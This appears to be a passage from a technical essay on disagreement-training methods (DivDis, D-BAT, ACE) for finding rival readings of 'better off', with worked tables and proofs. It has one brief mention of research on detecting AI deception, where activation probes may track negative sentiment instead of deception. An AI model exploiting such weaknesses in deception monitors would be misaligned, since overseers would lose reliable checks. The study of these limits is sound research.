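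Surveys like this could also provide a better test than HappyFaces. Researchers could ask each respondent for a written account of their life as well as answers to both kinds of question. The source data would contain only people whose two answers match, and the target data would contain everyone, with the answers hidden. After training, researchers could use the hidden answers to check whether one head had learned to predict feelings and the other satisfaction. The accounts would need to be detailed, since facts such as income and marital status predict feelings poorly.

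No survey of this kind can separate the desire reading of "better off" from the satisfaction reading, because a woman whose husband is secretly unfaithful will answer as though he were faithful.

The word "happy" may also have a reading that the table leaves out, in which it means feeling good and living decently. *True Happiness* (Phillips, De Freitas and colleagues, 2017) reported experiments in which people were less willing to call someone happy if they thought that person's life was immoral. Different beliefs about how the person felt did not explain the effect, which also appeared among academics who study happiness. This moral reading gives the same answer as the pleasure reading on every life in the table, as long as none of those people is immoral. To separate the two readings, the target set would need to include someone who feels good but lives immorally.

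### Which odd lives the target set needs

The table of four odd lives can serve as a specification for the target data. For each pair of readings, the next table lists the lives on which they disagree, the share of the four lives this makes up, and the resulting mix rate when the four lives make up 20% of the target set, at 5% each.

| Readings | Lives on which they disagree | Share of the four cases | Mix rate |
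|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure and objective goods (P–O) | All four | 4/4 | 20% |
| Pleasure and desire (P–D) | Deceived, induced pleasure, gloomy achiever | 3/4 | 15% |
| Pleasure and satisfaction (P–S) | Induced pleasure, gloomy achiever | 2/4 | 10% |
| Satisfaction and objective goods (S–O) | Deceived, content with little | 2/4 | 10% |
| Satisfaction and desire (S–D) | Deceived | 1/4 | 5% |
| Desire and objective goods (D–O) | Content with little | 1/4 | 5% |

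If the target set contains no deceived people, training cannot separate the satisfaction reading of "better off" from the desire reading, even with a better loss or more heads. Likewise, it cannot separate desire from objective goods if the target set contains nobody who is content with very little. A user who saw three distinct heads might then conclude that "better off" has only three meanings, when the target set lacked examples of the kind of life needed to distinguish a fourth.

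Either of the other two cases, the person with induced pleasure or the gloomy achiever, is enough to separate pleasure from satisfaction, so three kinds of odd life can keep all four readings distinct. But the gloomy achiever is the more useful of the two. Without him, everyone who is better off on objective goods is also better off on desire, everyone better off on desire is also better off on satisfaction, and everyone better off on satisfaction is also better off on pleasure. Any two readings would then disagree in only one direction, and the version of ACE that requires disagreements in both directions would have no correct pair to find.

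Changing the proportions helps only a little. Let $w_1$ to $w_4$ be the shares of the four cases in the target set, in the order of the original table. The three pairs that are hardest to separate have mix rates of

$$r_{SD}=w_1,\qquad r_{PS}=w_2+w_3,\qquad r_{DO}=w_4.$$

The three pairs' mix rates add up to the total share of odd lives, so raising one lowers another. The smallest rate is highest when all three are equal. If 20% of lives are odd, each pair then has a mix rate of 6.7%. Even a target set with no ordinary lives could give each pair only 33%.

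No single setting suits every pair, because each loss works best at its own mix rate, as Benoit and colleagues showed. In the 20% target set, an ACE bound of 5% on total disagreement is valid for all six pairs, but it is only a quarter of the true rate for pleasure and objective goods. A bound of 20% is valid only for that pair. D-BAT works best at a mix rate of 100%, which is possible only for the same pair, and only if every life in the target set is odd.

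DivDis, whose loss favours independent readings, has a more basic problem with three of the pairs. Everyone in this table who gets what they want is also satisfied, so a "yes" from the desire head would always mean a "yes" from the satisfaction head. The two readings therefore can't be independent at any mix rate, provided the target set includes some ordinary good lives and some ordinary bad ones. The same applies to satisfaction and objective goods, and to desire and objective goods.

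One solution is to train separately on several target sets, each with only one kind of odd life. Deceived people are better off under the pleasure and satisfaction readings, but not under the desire and objective goods readings. People with induced pleasure are better off only under the pleasure reading, and people content with very little are better off under every reading except objective goods. Each reading gives a different combination of answers across the three sets, so three training runs would identify all four. The user could choose the mix rate for each run.

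This requires someone to sort the odd lives by kind before training, and so to understand why each one is odd. It also makes it harder to recognise a head that has learned nothing about welfare. If every unusual life in a target set belongs to a deceived person, a head that outputs "not better off" for any unfamiliar description will match one that has learned the desire reading.

Adding another kind of life would help separate the satisfaction and desire readings. Mazeika and colleagues repeat an example from Parfit about cheap, highly addictive pills that bring no pleasure. Imagine a woman who is addicted to them, always has a supply and considers her life a failure. If every strong desire counts, she keeps getting what she wants, so desire labels her 1 and satisfaction labels her 0. The two readings would then disagree on two of five odd lives instead of one of four, and each would give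 the higher label in one of the two. This works only for some versions of the desire theory. If what counts is a person's preference about her life as a whole, desire also labels her 0, and she gets the same four labels as someone with an ordinary bad life.

### The circularity objection

The table includes the deceived man because philosophers had already noticed that feeling loved differs from being loved. If people must know the rival readings to write the cases that separate them, disagreement training seems to reveal only readings they already knew.

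HappyFaces has the same weakness. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong said that using two classifiers for it reflects a human judgement about which features are important. The people who made the images decided in advance that expressions and captions would not always match. A team that made this kind of decision using the standard philosophical theories might never include the cheerful crook in its data, and its classifier heads would not reveal the omission.

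A defender of the methods can reply that unlabelled cases can be collected from the world instead of written, and that the people who collect them don't need to know why they matter. Heart surgeons didn't stop their patients' hearts to test the definition of death, but a hospital that kept all its records would have had records of patients whose hearts had stopped and who went home the following week. Franklin and colleagues argue that concept extrapolation requires continual retraining on new data for much the same reason, since the world keeps producing cases that old definitions don't fit. For welfare, a team could gather a huge number of diaries, biographies and case notes and use the heads to find the lives on which they can disagree.

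This reply works well for pleasure and satisfaction. The Gallup sample contains many people who rate their lives highly but had a miserable day, even though nobody designed it to include them.

Training classifiers to disagree works less well for rare cases. Suppose one biography in 200 describes a deceived person. If a training program draws 64 target examples at a time, about 73% of its batches will contain no such person, because $0.995^{64}\approx0.73$. ACE with a bound of 10% would still select about six examples from every batch. Most of these would have to involve some other disagreement, and the common difference between mood and satisfaction is an obvious candidate. Collecting more biographies would add deceived people without increasing their share of the data.

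The deceived man poses a special problem because his diary would read like that of a man with loyal friends. Many of the examples in ETHICS are in the first person, as are diaries and many of the personal stories posted online. A team could collect millions of them without finding one in which the writer reveals a deception he hasn't yet discovered. It would need biographies, court records or letters from several people, and it would know to look for these only if it already suspected that undiscovered deception might matter. Without that suspicion, collecting first-person accounts would almost guarantee that the data can't separate the satisfaction reading from the desire reading.

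Choosing where to collect data also involves a theory, even if nobody states it. Mazeika and colleagues gathered clips they expected to arouse strong emotions from forums and hashtags, including ones for happy, sad and creepy videos. That was sensible for a study of feelings, but it makes quiet achievements and modest ambitions less likely to appear in the data.

Another way to collect cases without understanding them is to keep the ones people dispute. The disagreements would at least come from the labellers instead of a philosopher's list, but many would be accidental and add noise to the target set. When workers in India relabelled ETHICS examples about right and wrong, their majority answers matched the original labels 93.9% of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that many of the remaining differences came from unfamiliar idioms and other misunderstandings.

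Large collections also contain many irrelevant differences that the heads could disagree about. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a language model on the utilitarianism rankings, and it scored a cup described as half full at 0.2 and one described as half empty at −1.7. Wording varies in any collection of texts by different writers, so the heads could disagree over cheerful and gloomy phrasing long before they disagreed over the few lives that separate two theories.

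The objection is still too strong if it means that users must already have a complete theory. A person can find the deceived man's case puzzling without knowing why, and can collect a hundred similar stories because of that doubt. Two heads might then also disagree about lives the person may never have considered, such as that of a scientist whose celebrated discovery turns out, after her death, to be false. The user suspects that something separates these lives from ordinary good ones, and the disagreements between the heads suggest how far the difference extends.

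## How many readings the methods miss

A method can miss a reading because the vignettes leave out the facts it depends on, or because the target data contain none of the lives that distinguish it from the other readings. Even if a team avoids both problems by describing each life fully and including all four odd lives in the target set, disagreement training may still return only some of the four readings of "better off". The *recall of readings* is the share of known candidate readings that at least one trained head reproduces. If the heads reproduce pleasure and satisfaction but neither of the other two, recall is 50%.

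### Twenty heads on a square

The most encouraging result comes from the toy problem in which labelled points fill two opposite quarters of a square. Lee and colleagues trained DivDis on it with 20 heads instead of two, each limited to a straight boundary. The 20 boundaries spanned the whole range that fits the labels, from vertical to horizontal, including the diagonal one. Lee and colleagues concluded that DivDis can cover the near-optimal set well with enough heads.

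This particular set is easy to cover. A straight boundary that fits these labels must pass through the centre of the square or very close to it, so only its angle can vary. Twenty boundaries at evenly spaced angles would be less than 5° apart. Any other boundary that fits the labels would be within about 2.4° of one of them and agree with it on about 98% of points spread over the square.

DivDis also did well in two related tests. In the first, each of three inputs predicted the label, and DivDis with two, three or five heads came much closer than an ordinary ensemble to having each head rely on a single input. In the second, Lee and colleagues added noise to one coordinate, so that a boundary based on it misclassified some source points. Two heads still found both the vertical and the horizontal boundary. DivDis can therefore find a reading that is harder to learn than its rival and fits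 the labels slightly worse.

The readings of "better off" don't lie along a single line in this way. Changing one angle doesn't gradually turn the pleasure reading into the satisfaction reading and then into the desire reading. A large network can also bend its boundary around individual cases, so there are far more functions to cover.

### More labellings than heads can cover

Pagliardini and colleagues proposed D-BAT partly in the hope that its models would spread so widely over the functions that fit the source that one of them would lie near the correct function. Benoit and colleagues examined whether this is realistic. A sufficiently flexible network can fit the source labels and still give any combination of answers on the disputed target cases. With $n$ disputed cases and two possible labels, there are $2^n$ combinations, which is 16 for four cases and about $1.3\times10^{30}$ for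 100.

Accepting approximate matches helps less than one might expect. Suppose a head only has to agree with a reading on 75 of 100 disputed cases. Each head then matches about one in 3.5 million of the possible labellings of those cases, so covering them all would take at least 3.5 million heads.

Forcing the heads to disagree doesn't solve the problem either. Benoit and colleagues state in their Proposition 2 that $2n-1$ heads can differ from one another on at least half of $n$ cases without any of them doing better than chance. The smallest example has three heads and two cases, both with the intended label 1.

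| Head | Case 1 | Case 2 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 50% |

Head A shares one answer with B and one with C, while B and C share none, so every pair agrees on at most half the cases. Together, the three heads produce every labelling except the intended one.

The proof uses the Hadamard code, a set of $2n$ strings of $n$ zeros and ones in which any two strings differ in at least half their positions. Benoit and colleagues swap 0s and 1s in certain positions so that one string becomes the intended labelling. They swap the same positions in every string, so the number of differences between any two strings stays the same. The other $2n-1$ strings therefore differ from the intended labelling in at least half their positions, and they serve as the heads.

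Such a code doesn't exist for every $n$. With three cases, the proposition calls for five heads, but no more than three can meet its conditions. The stated number is therefore too high for some values of $n$, although the proof works whenever $n$ is a power of two.

The four odd lives provide an example with $n=4$. In the order of the original table, their labels are 1101 for pleasure, 1011 for satisfaction, 0011 for desire and 0010 for objective goods. Suppose desire is the intended reading and a team trains seven heads with outputs 0000, 1111, 0101, 1010, 0110, 1001 and 1100. Any two heads agree on at most two of the four lives, and each agrees with desire on at most two. No head matches pleasure, satisfaction or objective goods either, so recall is zero.

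The proposition shows only that a group of heads can disagree as required and still be useless. It doesn't show that training would produce those seven heads. Benoit and colleagues conclude that the methods also need a learning procedure that favours the right kind of function.

Requiring a lot of disagreement can even rule out genuine readings. Satisfaction and desire agree on three of the four odd lives, as do desire and objective goods. So if no two heads could agree on more than half of these lives, the group couldn't contain all four readings.

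DivDis's loss creates a similar problem, though it doesn't impose a strict limit. In the earlier target set of 100 lives, four heads that reproduced the four readings would have an average mutual information of 0.56 bits per pair. If one head reproduced the desire reading and the others answered 1100, 0101 and 1010 on the odd lives, the average would be 0.45 bits. Because DivDis's disagreement term rewards lower mutual information, it would favour the heads with one recognisable reading over the heads with all four.

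### Training more heads

If two heads miss the intended reading, training more might find it. Benoit and colleagues tried up to five heads on Waterbirds with complete correlation, and on Office-Home, which contains pictures of 65 kinds of everyday object. For each method, they used the second-best network from an earlier comparison to see whether extra heads would make up for the weaker network. The table gives the best head's accuracy, on the worst group for Waterbirds and on average for Office-Home.

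| Data and method | 2 heads | 3 heads | 4 heads | 5 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, D-BAT | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% |
| Birds, DivDis | 49.4% | 51.7% | 49.6% | 48.4% |
| Objects, D-BAT | 61.9% | 62.6% | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| Objects, DivDis | 55.9% | 54.6% | 53.6% | 53.1% |

D-BAT's score on birds never changed because the second model remained the best, with the third, fourth and fifth each scoring only about 45%. DivDis's drop from 49.4% to 48.4% is too small to mean much, since the two-head result had a spread of 10.3 points across runs. Its decline on objects is more convincing because those scores varied by less than a point.

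These figures measure whether extra heads recover one intended label, which isn't the same as recall. A third head could learn another coherent way of sorting the birds without raising any score in the table. But the results give little reason to expect that the next three heads will learn a reading the first two missed.

DivDis's best head became less accurate on birds as the number of heads rose to 64. Benoit and colleagues suspect that beyond about eight heads, training no longer reduces the disagreement loss properly because the loss is an average over all pairs of heads.

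Averaging the loss over all pairs of heads could explain this. Two identical heads with balanced answers have a mutual information of 1 bit, which is the whole loss when there are only two heads. A group of 64 has 2,016 pairs, so one identical pair adds only about 0.0005 bits to the average, and separating them would barely reduce the loss. Benoit and colleagues suggest that penalising the most similar pair might work better than averaging.

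D-BAT wasn't tested with 64 heads because it trains a separate model for each head, which would take too much compute. D-BAT also has less room for disagreement as heads are added. On a yes-or-no case, four heads can at best split two against two, so at most four of their six pairs disagree. With 64 heads, the maximum is just over half the pairs.

### How the choice of network affects recall

The methods often find the intended labelling with only two heads, even though there are $10^{30}$ possible labellings. This is possible because training is far more likely to produce some labellings than others. Benoit and colleagues studied this using an *agreement score*. To score a labelling, they trained two copies of a network on it from different random starts, then measured how often the copies agreed on new images. A high score indicates a pattern that this kind of network learns readily.

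They applied the score to the ten classes of photographs from their mix-rate experiments, again split into two groups.

| Labelling | Agreement score | Accuracy on the intended label |
|---|---|---|
| Intended grouping | 0.83 | 100% |
| Second D-BAT model | 0.82 | 60.1% |
| Best DivDis head | 0.81 | 57.3% |
| Correct on the source, random elsewhere | 0.63 | 50% |

The heads' agreement scores were almost as high as that of the intended grouping, so they had clearly learned some regular pattern. But their accuracy was only a little above chance, so it was mostly the wrong pattern. Benoit's team built on work by Atanov and colleagues, who had found many labellings of the same photographs that networks learn well but that differ from the categories people use.

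Recall therefore depends on whether the particular network easily learns the readings people care about. Benoit and colleagues compared ten combinations of architecture and pretraining. The architectures were ResNet-50 and the vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of small patches. Some networks started untrained, and others were pretrained on ImageNet photographs with or without labels. The next table gives the accuracy of the two best combinations for each task, again using worst-group accuracy for birds.

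| Data and method | Best combination | Second best | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, D-BAT | ResNet, with labels: 67.7% | ViT, with labels: 57.2% | 10.5 |
| Birds, DivDis | ResNet, with labels: 70.5% | ResNet, without labels: 49.4% | 21.1 |
| Objects, D-BAT | ViT, with labels: 79.2% | ViT, without labels: 61.9% | 17.3 |
| Objects, DivDis | ViT, with labels: 70.7% | ResNet, with labels: 55.9% | 14.8 |

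The gaps of roughly 10 to 20 points are far larger than any improvement from adding heads. No combination was best for both tasks, and the vision transformer that gave DivDis its best result on objects scored only 22.7% on birds. General quality wasn't a reliable guide either, since the network with the highest ImageNet accuracy didn't come first in any row.

As in the earlier tests with and without pretraining, the reason is probably the features that the network starts with. If the backbone already has a feature that distinguishes water birds from land birds, a DivDis head only has to give it enough weight. Otherwise, training must build the feature from source examples in which the background predicts the label just as well.

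The same could happen with written descriptions of lives. A language network trained mostly on film reviews might already have a feature for cheerful wording but none for whether people achieved their goals. Its heads would then be more likely to learn something close to the pleasure reading than the desire reading. A user might conclude that "better off" has no desire reading, even though the method would have found one using a network trained on biographies.

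Benoit and colleagues suggest giving each head a different architecture and different pretraining. That seems a better way to improve recall than adding more heads of the same kind, since a reading that is hard for one network to learn may be easy for another. But different networks can share a bias, which limits the benefit. All three types that Scimeca and colleagues tested, for example, were biased towards colour.

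### ACE with more than two readings

ACE becomes harder to use for a different reason as the number of readings grows. Daniels and colleagues define a *disagreement group* as a particular combination of answers in which at least two readings differ. With $F$ yes-or-no readings, there are $2^F$ combinations. Two of these involve no disagreement, because every reading answers yes or every reading answers no, so the number of disagreement groups is

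$$2^F-2.$$

By default, ACE divides its lower bound on the mix rate evenly among the groups and rounds the number of cases down. The table uses a bound of 0.1 and compares a set of 1,000 vignettes with a training batch of 64.

| Readings | Disagreement groups | Cases per group in 1,000 | Cases per group in 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 16 | 1 |
| 4 | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| 5 | 30 | 3 | 0 |
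| 10 | 1,022 | 0 | 0 |

With four readings and batches of 64, each group's share is less than half a case. ACE would round that down to zero and select no cases, leaving only the ordinary loss on the source data. The team would need batches of at least 140 vignettes, or a higher bound, to select one case per group. With ten readings and the same bound, they would need batches of more than 10,000.

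Larger batches wouldn't help with empty groups. Only four of the 14 combinations occur in the table of lives, one for each odd case. For example, nobody in the table is better off on the desire reading alone. ACE would still select seven vignettes for that group and, on each, train at least one head towards the wrong answer for its reading. The ten empty groups would account for 70 of ACE's 98 selections.

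Heads that reproduced the four readings perfectly would therefore have a high loss. ACE's guarantee doesn't apply here because the bound for each empty group exceeds the group's true share of zero.

The version of ACE that combines all groups into one total avoids this problem. With 1,000 vignettes and a bound of 0.1, it selects the 100 combinations of vignette and group to which the heads currently assign the highest probability. But all 100 can come from the same group.

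Suppose one head learns pleasure and three others all learn desire. The set of 1,000 includes 100 people who are better off on the pleasure reading but not on the desire reading, namely the deceived and those with induced pleasure. Selecting these 100 gives a loss of zero. The team would have trained four heads and recovered two readings, and could not tell from the loss that anything was missing.

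A team could restrict ACE to the four groups that occur, but only if it already knew the table of readings. It is unclear how ACE would perform with four heads. Daniels and colleagues wrote their definitions for any number of readings, but they trained only two heads in each experiment and limited their proofs to two readings.

### Measuring recall with planted readings

Researchers can measure recall by planting readings they already know. They choose several ways of labelling the inputs, build source data on which all of them agree, and collect target data on which they differ. They hide the target labels during training, then use them to check which readings the heads have recovered. If $A(f_k,C_i)$ is the share of disputed target cases on which head $f_k$ agrees with reading $C_i$, and $\tau$ is the agreement needed to count as a match, then

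$$\text{recall}=\frac{1}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F}\mathbf{1}\Big[\max_k A(f_k,C_i)\ge\tau\Big].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ stands for 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

Measuring agreement only on disputed cases can greatly change recall. In the target set of 100 lives, a head that reproduced satisfaction would agree with desire on 95% of lives and with pleasure and objective goods on 90% each. If $\tau$ were 0.9 and the researchers counted every life, that head alone would give a recall of 100%. On the 20 disputed lives, it would agree with desire on 75% and with pleasure and objective goods on 50% each, so only satisfaction would count.

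Lee and colleagues ran a test of this kind with the image collages that Teney and colleagues used. Each collage joins a handwritten digit, a house number, a picture of clothing and a small colour photograph. All four predict the label in the source data but vary independently in the target data, so every pair of readings has the mix rate that suits DivDis. The table gives the best head's accuracy for each kind of picture, with the upper bound that Lee and colleagues list.

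| | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
| DivDis, 2 heads | 98.1% | 66.5% | 62.5% | 51.5% |
| DivDis, 4 heads | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |

Chance is 50%, so a fair comparison is how much of the distance from chance to the upper bound the best head covered. The best of four heads covered 99% of that distance for digits, 63% for house numbers, 59% for clothing and 18% for photographs. Recall was one in four if a reading counts as recovered at 90% of the distance, and three in four if it counts at 50%, so any report of recall has to specify the threshold.

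The two-head result also shows that a good score isn't always evidence of a distinct reading. A head that is right about the digit 98.1% of the time can't do much better than chance on the other pictures, because they vary independently of the digit. So the scores on both house numbers and clothing must come from the other head. Either it learned a blend of the two, or the scores combine several runs in which it learned different things.

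Four heads did better than two on the collages, which contain four planted readings, so there were more readings for the additional heads to learn. This may explain the apparent conflict with the findings of Benoit and colleagues. Lee and colleagues stress that the number of heads should match the number of features, but a team studying "better off" wouldn't know how many features there are.

The photograph was the hardest of the four to learn, even without competition from the other three, and DivDis barely found it. Using larger images didn't help, and four heads scored 52.7% on it. Teney and colleagues' gradient method reached 58.4% on the original images with 16 separate models. Lee and colleagues note that with up to 96 models, it did better than DivDis overall.

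A similar test for welfare could use vignettes written to fit each reading. The test would be more informative if researchers also planted cues of varying difficulty, such as a single word in the text, a fact mentioned once, or a conclusion that requires combining several events, and reported recall at each level. If the heads recovered nine of ten single-word cues but only two of ten that required combining events, their failure to find a desire reading would be very weak evidence that there wasn't one.

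### Readings that nobody planted

Recall on planted readings does not establish how many unknown readings there are. Suppose the heads recover three of four planted readings and also find six recognisable readings that nobody planted. If they find the same share of unplanted readings, there should be eight of those, and the heads have missed two. This estimate assumes that unplanted readings are as easy to learn as planted ones. Researchers plant readings that they can describe clearly and write cases for, and a reading that nobody has put into words may be much harder for a network to learn.

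Comparing separate training runs has a similar problem. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking those in one catch and counting how many marked fish appear in the next. If two training runs each found six readings, with four in common, the same method would estimate that there are $6\times6/4=9$ readings in total. The method works well only if all the fish are equally easy to catch. Networks that share a bias will keep finding the same easy readings, so the estimate will probably be too low. A reading that no network can learn has no effect on the estimate.

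One can also estimate how much of the near-optimal set the heads cover, which doesn't require a list of readings. Statisticians call a set of models with nearly equal accuracy a *Rashomon set*, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Lee and colleagues describe their near-optimal sets as extending this idea to problems with unlabelled target data.

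If a Rashomon set is small enough, a program can list every member and measure coverage directly. A deep network can represent far too many functions to list, so a researcher would have to estimate coverage from a sample. Ordinary training would mostly sample functions that the network learns easily. If disagreement training tends to find the same functions, its coverage will look better than it is.

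Heads can have complete coverage but low recall if the standard for a match is loose. The four odd lives have only 16 possible answer patterns. Suppose a team trains eight heads, one that reproduces desire and seven that give the patterns in the earlier example. Each of the 16 patterns then agrees with some head on at least three of the four lives, so the heads cover the entire set if three is enough for a match. But that standard can't distinguish desire from satisfaction or objective goods, because each differs from desire on only one life. The heads have recovered only desire, so recall is 25%.

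## Telling a rival reading from an artefact, and choosing among readings

Disagreement training can also make the opposite error by producing a disagreement that reflects no real reading. Suppose one of two heads follows the number of words in a vignette. It may fit every source label and disagree with the other head as often as the loss requires, but nobody means "described at length" by "better off". This is an *artefact head*, one that disagrees with the others without tracking any reading a person would recognise.

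### Heads that match no reading

An artefact head may just reverse another head's answers on the target data. DivDis's loss discourages complete reversal, but Benoit and colleagues proved that D-BAT can produce it when the mix rate is too low. On the four odd lives, a head that reverses pleasure matches objective goods, a real rival, while one that reverses desire matches no reading in the table. Each disagrees with the head it reverses on all four lives, so the amount of disagreement doesn't show which one is the artefact, and someone has to read the cases to find out.

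Another possibility is a blend of two concepts, which Daniels and colleagues call a concept interpolation. They expect DivDis to be prone to blends because its loss doesn't push boundaries away from dense groups of examples. With D-BAT, the problem arises when neither concept is much easier to learn than the other. Ordinary training then tends to draw a boundary that depends on both, so the first model is already a blend and the second learns to disagree with it. Daniels and colleagues think this probably explains D-BAT's low median accuracy in their tests.

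One sign that a head blends readings is that it gives different labels to lives of the same kind. A pleasure head labels all 50 gloomy achievers in the set of 1,000 vignettes "not better off". A head that adds up mood and achievement labels some of them "better off", depending on how gloomy they are and how much they have achieved.

Some blends are theories, however. At the end of his appendix on theories of well-being, Parfit considered the view that pleasure and objective goods have value only together. On that view, none of the four odd lives is better off, because each lacks one or the other. A head that had learned to answer "not better off" to anything unfamiliar would give the same four labels. To tell this artefact from the combined view, the team would need an unusual life with both qualities, such as a cheerful lighthouse keeper who has devoted friends and makes discoveries about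 seabirds. The keeper is better off on the combined view, but the artefact head would still answer "not better off".

Heads can also use a feature unrelated to the label's meaning, which Daniels and colleagues call a fundamental limitation of ACE. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives an example in text. Researchers kept positive restaurant reviews only if they mentioned the ambiance and negative ones only if they didn't, and the model learned to predict a positive review whenever ambiance came up. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a similar problem for smile detectors, in which a watermark's opacity correlates with the label.

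A length head, which classifies vignettes by word count, could arise in the same way. Suppose the writers of the source vignettes used more than 150 words for every good life and fewer for every bad one. Different writers produced the 1,000 target vignettes, and half of these exceed 150 words, whatever the life is like. The length head would fit the source data perfectly and disagree with a pleasure head on half the target vignettes.

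This pair would score well on all three losses. The heads' predictions are independent, so DivDis's mutual information is 0 bits, lower than for any two readings in the table of lives. ACE with a bound of 0.1 gives the pair a loss of zero if both heads are fully confident, because each head alone predicts "better off" for far more than 50 vignettes. For D-BAT, suppose the first model follows pleasure and both models predict with 90% confidence. A second model that follows length has an average penalty of 0.96, compared with 1.41 for one that follows objective goods. DivDis and D-BAT would therefore favour the length head over a real rival.

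Daniels and colleagues suggest that future methods could penalise differences between the network's internal representations of source and target examples. That might not help here, because both sets contain equal numbers of long and short vignettes.

Tone is harder to detect than length because a head that follows cheerful wording would probably label the gloomy achiever 0 and the other three odd lives 1, which matches the pleasure column. *Position* (2026) describes a similar problem in research on deception by AI models, where classifiers trained on a model's internal activity may respond to negative sentiment or high-stakes vocabulary instead of deception.

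### Checking what a head has learned

A heat map can show which regions of an image most influenced a head's answer. Lee and colleagues used Grad-CAM to make heat maps for two DivDis heads on an MNIST-CIFAR image, which joins a digit to a vehicle. Both heads gave the same label, but one had relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. Someone who wanted a vehicle classifier could use that single source image to choose the right head, without labelling any target data. Lee and colleagues found six more images that were just as informative. If a dataset includes outlines of the objects, a program could compare those outlines with the heat maps.

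A heat map shows which part of an image a head used, but not which property of that part. If two heads applied different standards to a faint smile, both their maps would highlight the mouth. For a vignette, the map would highlight words, so it might not show that a head had relied on length, which isn't located in any particular word. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) raises the broader concern that explanations of a finished model may fail to reveal a misleading cue when nobody knows what to look for.

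Users can also read the cases on which the heads disagree most. If only one head classifies 50 people as better off, and all 50 are deceived about their friends, they will probably notice the pattern. But people easily find patterns in small samples, and the most disputed cases may not be typical of the rest.

Recent interpretability research, which studies what networks have learned, offers ways to test such impressions. *Glyph* (2026) describes a method for clinical data in which a language model receives 20 samples that strongly activate a feature inside a network and 20 that activate it barely or not at all. The model writes one sentence about what distinguishes the strongly activating samples, and researchers test that description on held-out data. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a common test for features of text. A language model receives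 only the description and predicts where the feature will be active, and the description scores well if the predictions correlate with the feature's actual activity.

Researchers could adapt this approach to a pair of heads by giving a language model 20 vignettes that only the first head labels "better off" and 20 that only the second does, and asking it to describe the difference. They would then check whether the description predicts how the heads label new vignettes. A wrong description might still predict the labels fairly well. For example, the model might describe the length head as favouring "rich and varied lives", because long vignettes tend to mention more events.

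*UNMASK* (2026) presents a method aimed at surface cues of this kind. A language model looks for patterns that recur in the training texts but aren't logically necessary for the task, and writes each one as a true-or-false test that a computer can run. One test might be whether a vignette has more than 150 words, and researchers could count how often the result matches a head's answer.

*UNMASK* also uses edited texts, which would be particularly useful for testing whether a head relies on tone. Researchers could rewrite the gloomy achiever's story in warm, lively prose while keeping every statement about how he feels. A pleasure head should still label him 0, but a tone head would switch its label to 1. Adding neutral details to a short vignette would test for reliance on length in the same way.

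Descriptions of what a head has learned also have limits. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) note in *Semantic Regexes* that descriptions in ordinary language can be vague and inconsistent, and they propose a more structured language. "The person is doing well" would be a useless description of a welfare head because it fits all four readings. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) reports that a language model described image features better when it had both example images and the results of directly changing the feature inside the network.

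Rejecting a description because it doesn't resemble the intended concept would also be a mistake. *UNBOX* (2026), which describes image classifiers using only their output probabilities, includes the example of a daisy classifier that relied on the vegetation behind the flowers. A description of that classifier that mentions only leaves would be accurate. A user who expected to find a desire head might revise an accurate description of a length head until it sounded like a theory.

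Another check is to train more networks. If a head reflects a regular pattern, networks with other random starts or architectures should be able to learn it too. The agreement score between two copies of a network retrained on the head's answers tests this. *Task Discovery* (Atanov, Filatov and colleagues, 2022) compared 20 groupings of photographs by ordinary categories with 20 random labellings. The ordinary groupings scored clearly higher with all three architectures tested. A head whose answers get a low score is therefore probably an artefact.

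A high score is much weaker evidence of a real reading. One of the high-scoring labellings that Atanov and colleagues found seemed to sort photographs by background. A head that sorts texts by length would probably score well too, because length is a simple property. Random labels also scored higher when there were very few training images, possibly because the networks changed little during training. For a team with a few hundred vignettes, a high score is reassuring only if random labels score much lower on the same vignettes.

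### Choosing a head with a few labels

Choosing among trained heads with extra information is called *disambiguation*, and it is the second stage of DivDis. The program ranks the target cases by the total distance between the heads' answers,

$$d(x)=\sum_{i<j}|f_i(x)-f_j(x)|,$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the probability that head $i$ gives to the label 1. A person labels the $m$ cases at the top of the ranking, and the program keeps the head that matches most of those labels. Lee and colleagues normally used two heads and 16 labels.

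Choosing among readings takes very few labels. On versions of Waterbirds and the celebrity photographs with complete correlation, DivDis with 4 labelled target examples outperformed two other methods with 128. One added the labelled examples to ordinary training, and the other used them to retrain the last layer of an ordinary network. DivDis had the advantage of unlabelled target photographs, and it used its labels for an easier task, which was only to pick one of two finished classifiers.

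On MNIST-CIFAR, a single label was enough to find the better head. Labelling 32 randomly chosen cases also worked. People can label random cases before training, but they waste effort on cases where the heads agree.

The benefit was smaller on chest X-rays. Some patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain in their chest, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the condition. Lee and colleagues trained two heads and used 16 labels to choose one. For patients without a drain, the chosen head scored 0.737 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, slightly above the 0.717 for ERM. The chosen head probably relied more on the lung.

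Lee and colleagues also proved how many random labels are sufficient to find the best of $N$ heads with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$m=\frac{2(\ln 2N-\ln\delta)}{\Delta^2}.$$

$\Delta$ is the gap between the error rates of the best and second-best heads on the target data. Suppose three heads follow pleasure, satisfaction and objective goods, and the user means satisfaction. If a fifth of the target lives are odd, and the four kinds of odd life are equally common, each of the other two heads is wrong about 10% of lives. The formula then requires 958 labels for 95% certainty, which is very cautious because it allows for almost any pattern of errors. With these heads and a consistent user, about 35 random labels would be enough, because the user needs only one life that rules out pleasure and one that rules out objective goods.

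Ranking the cases should reduce this to a handful. The table gives invented probabilities of "better off" for the four odd lives.

| Life | Pleasure head | Satisfaction head | Objective-goods head | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contented but deceived | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 1.80 |
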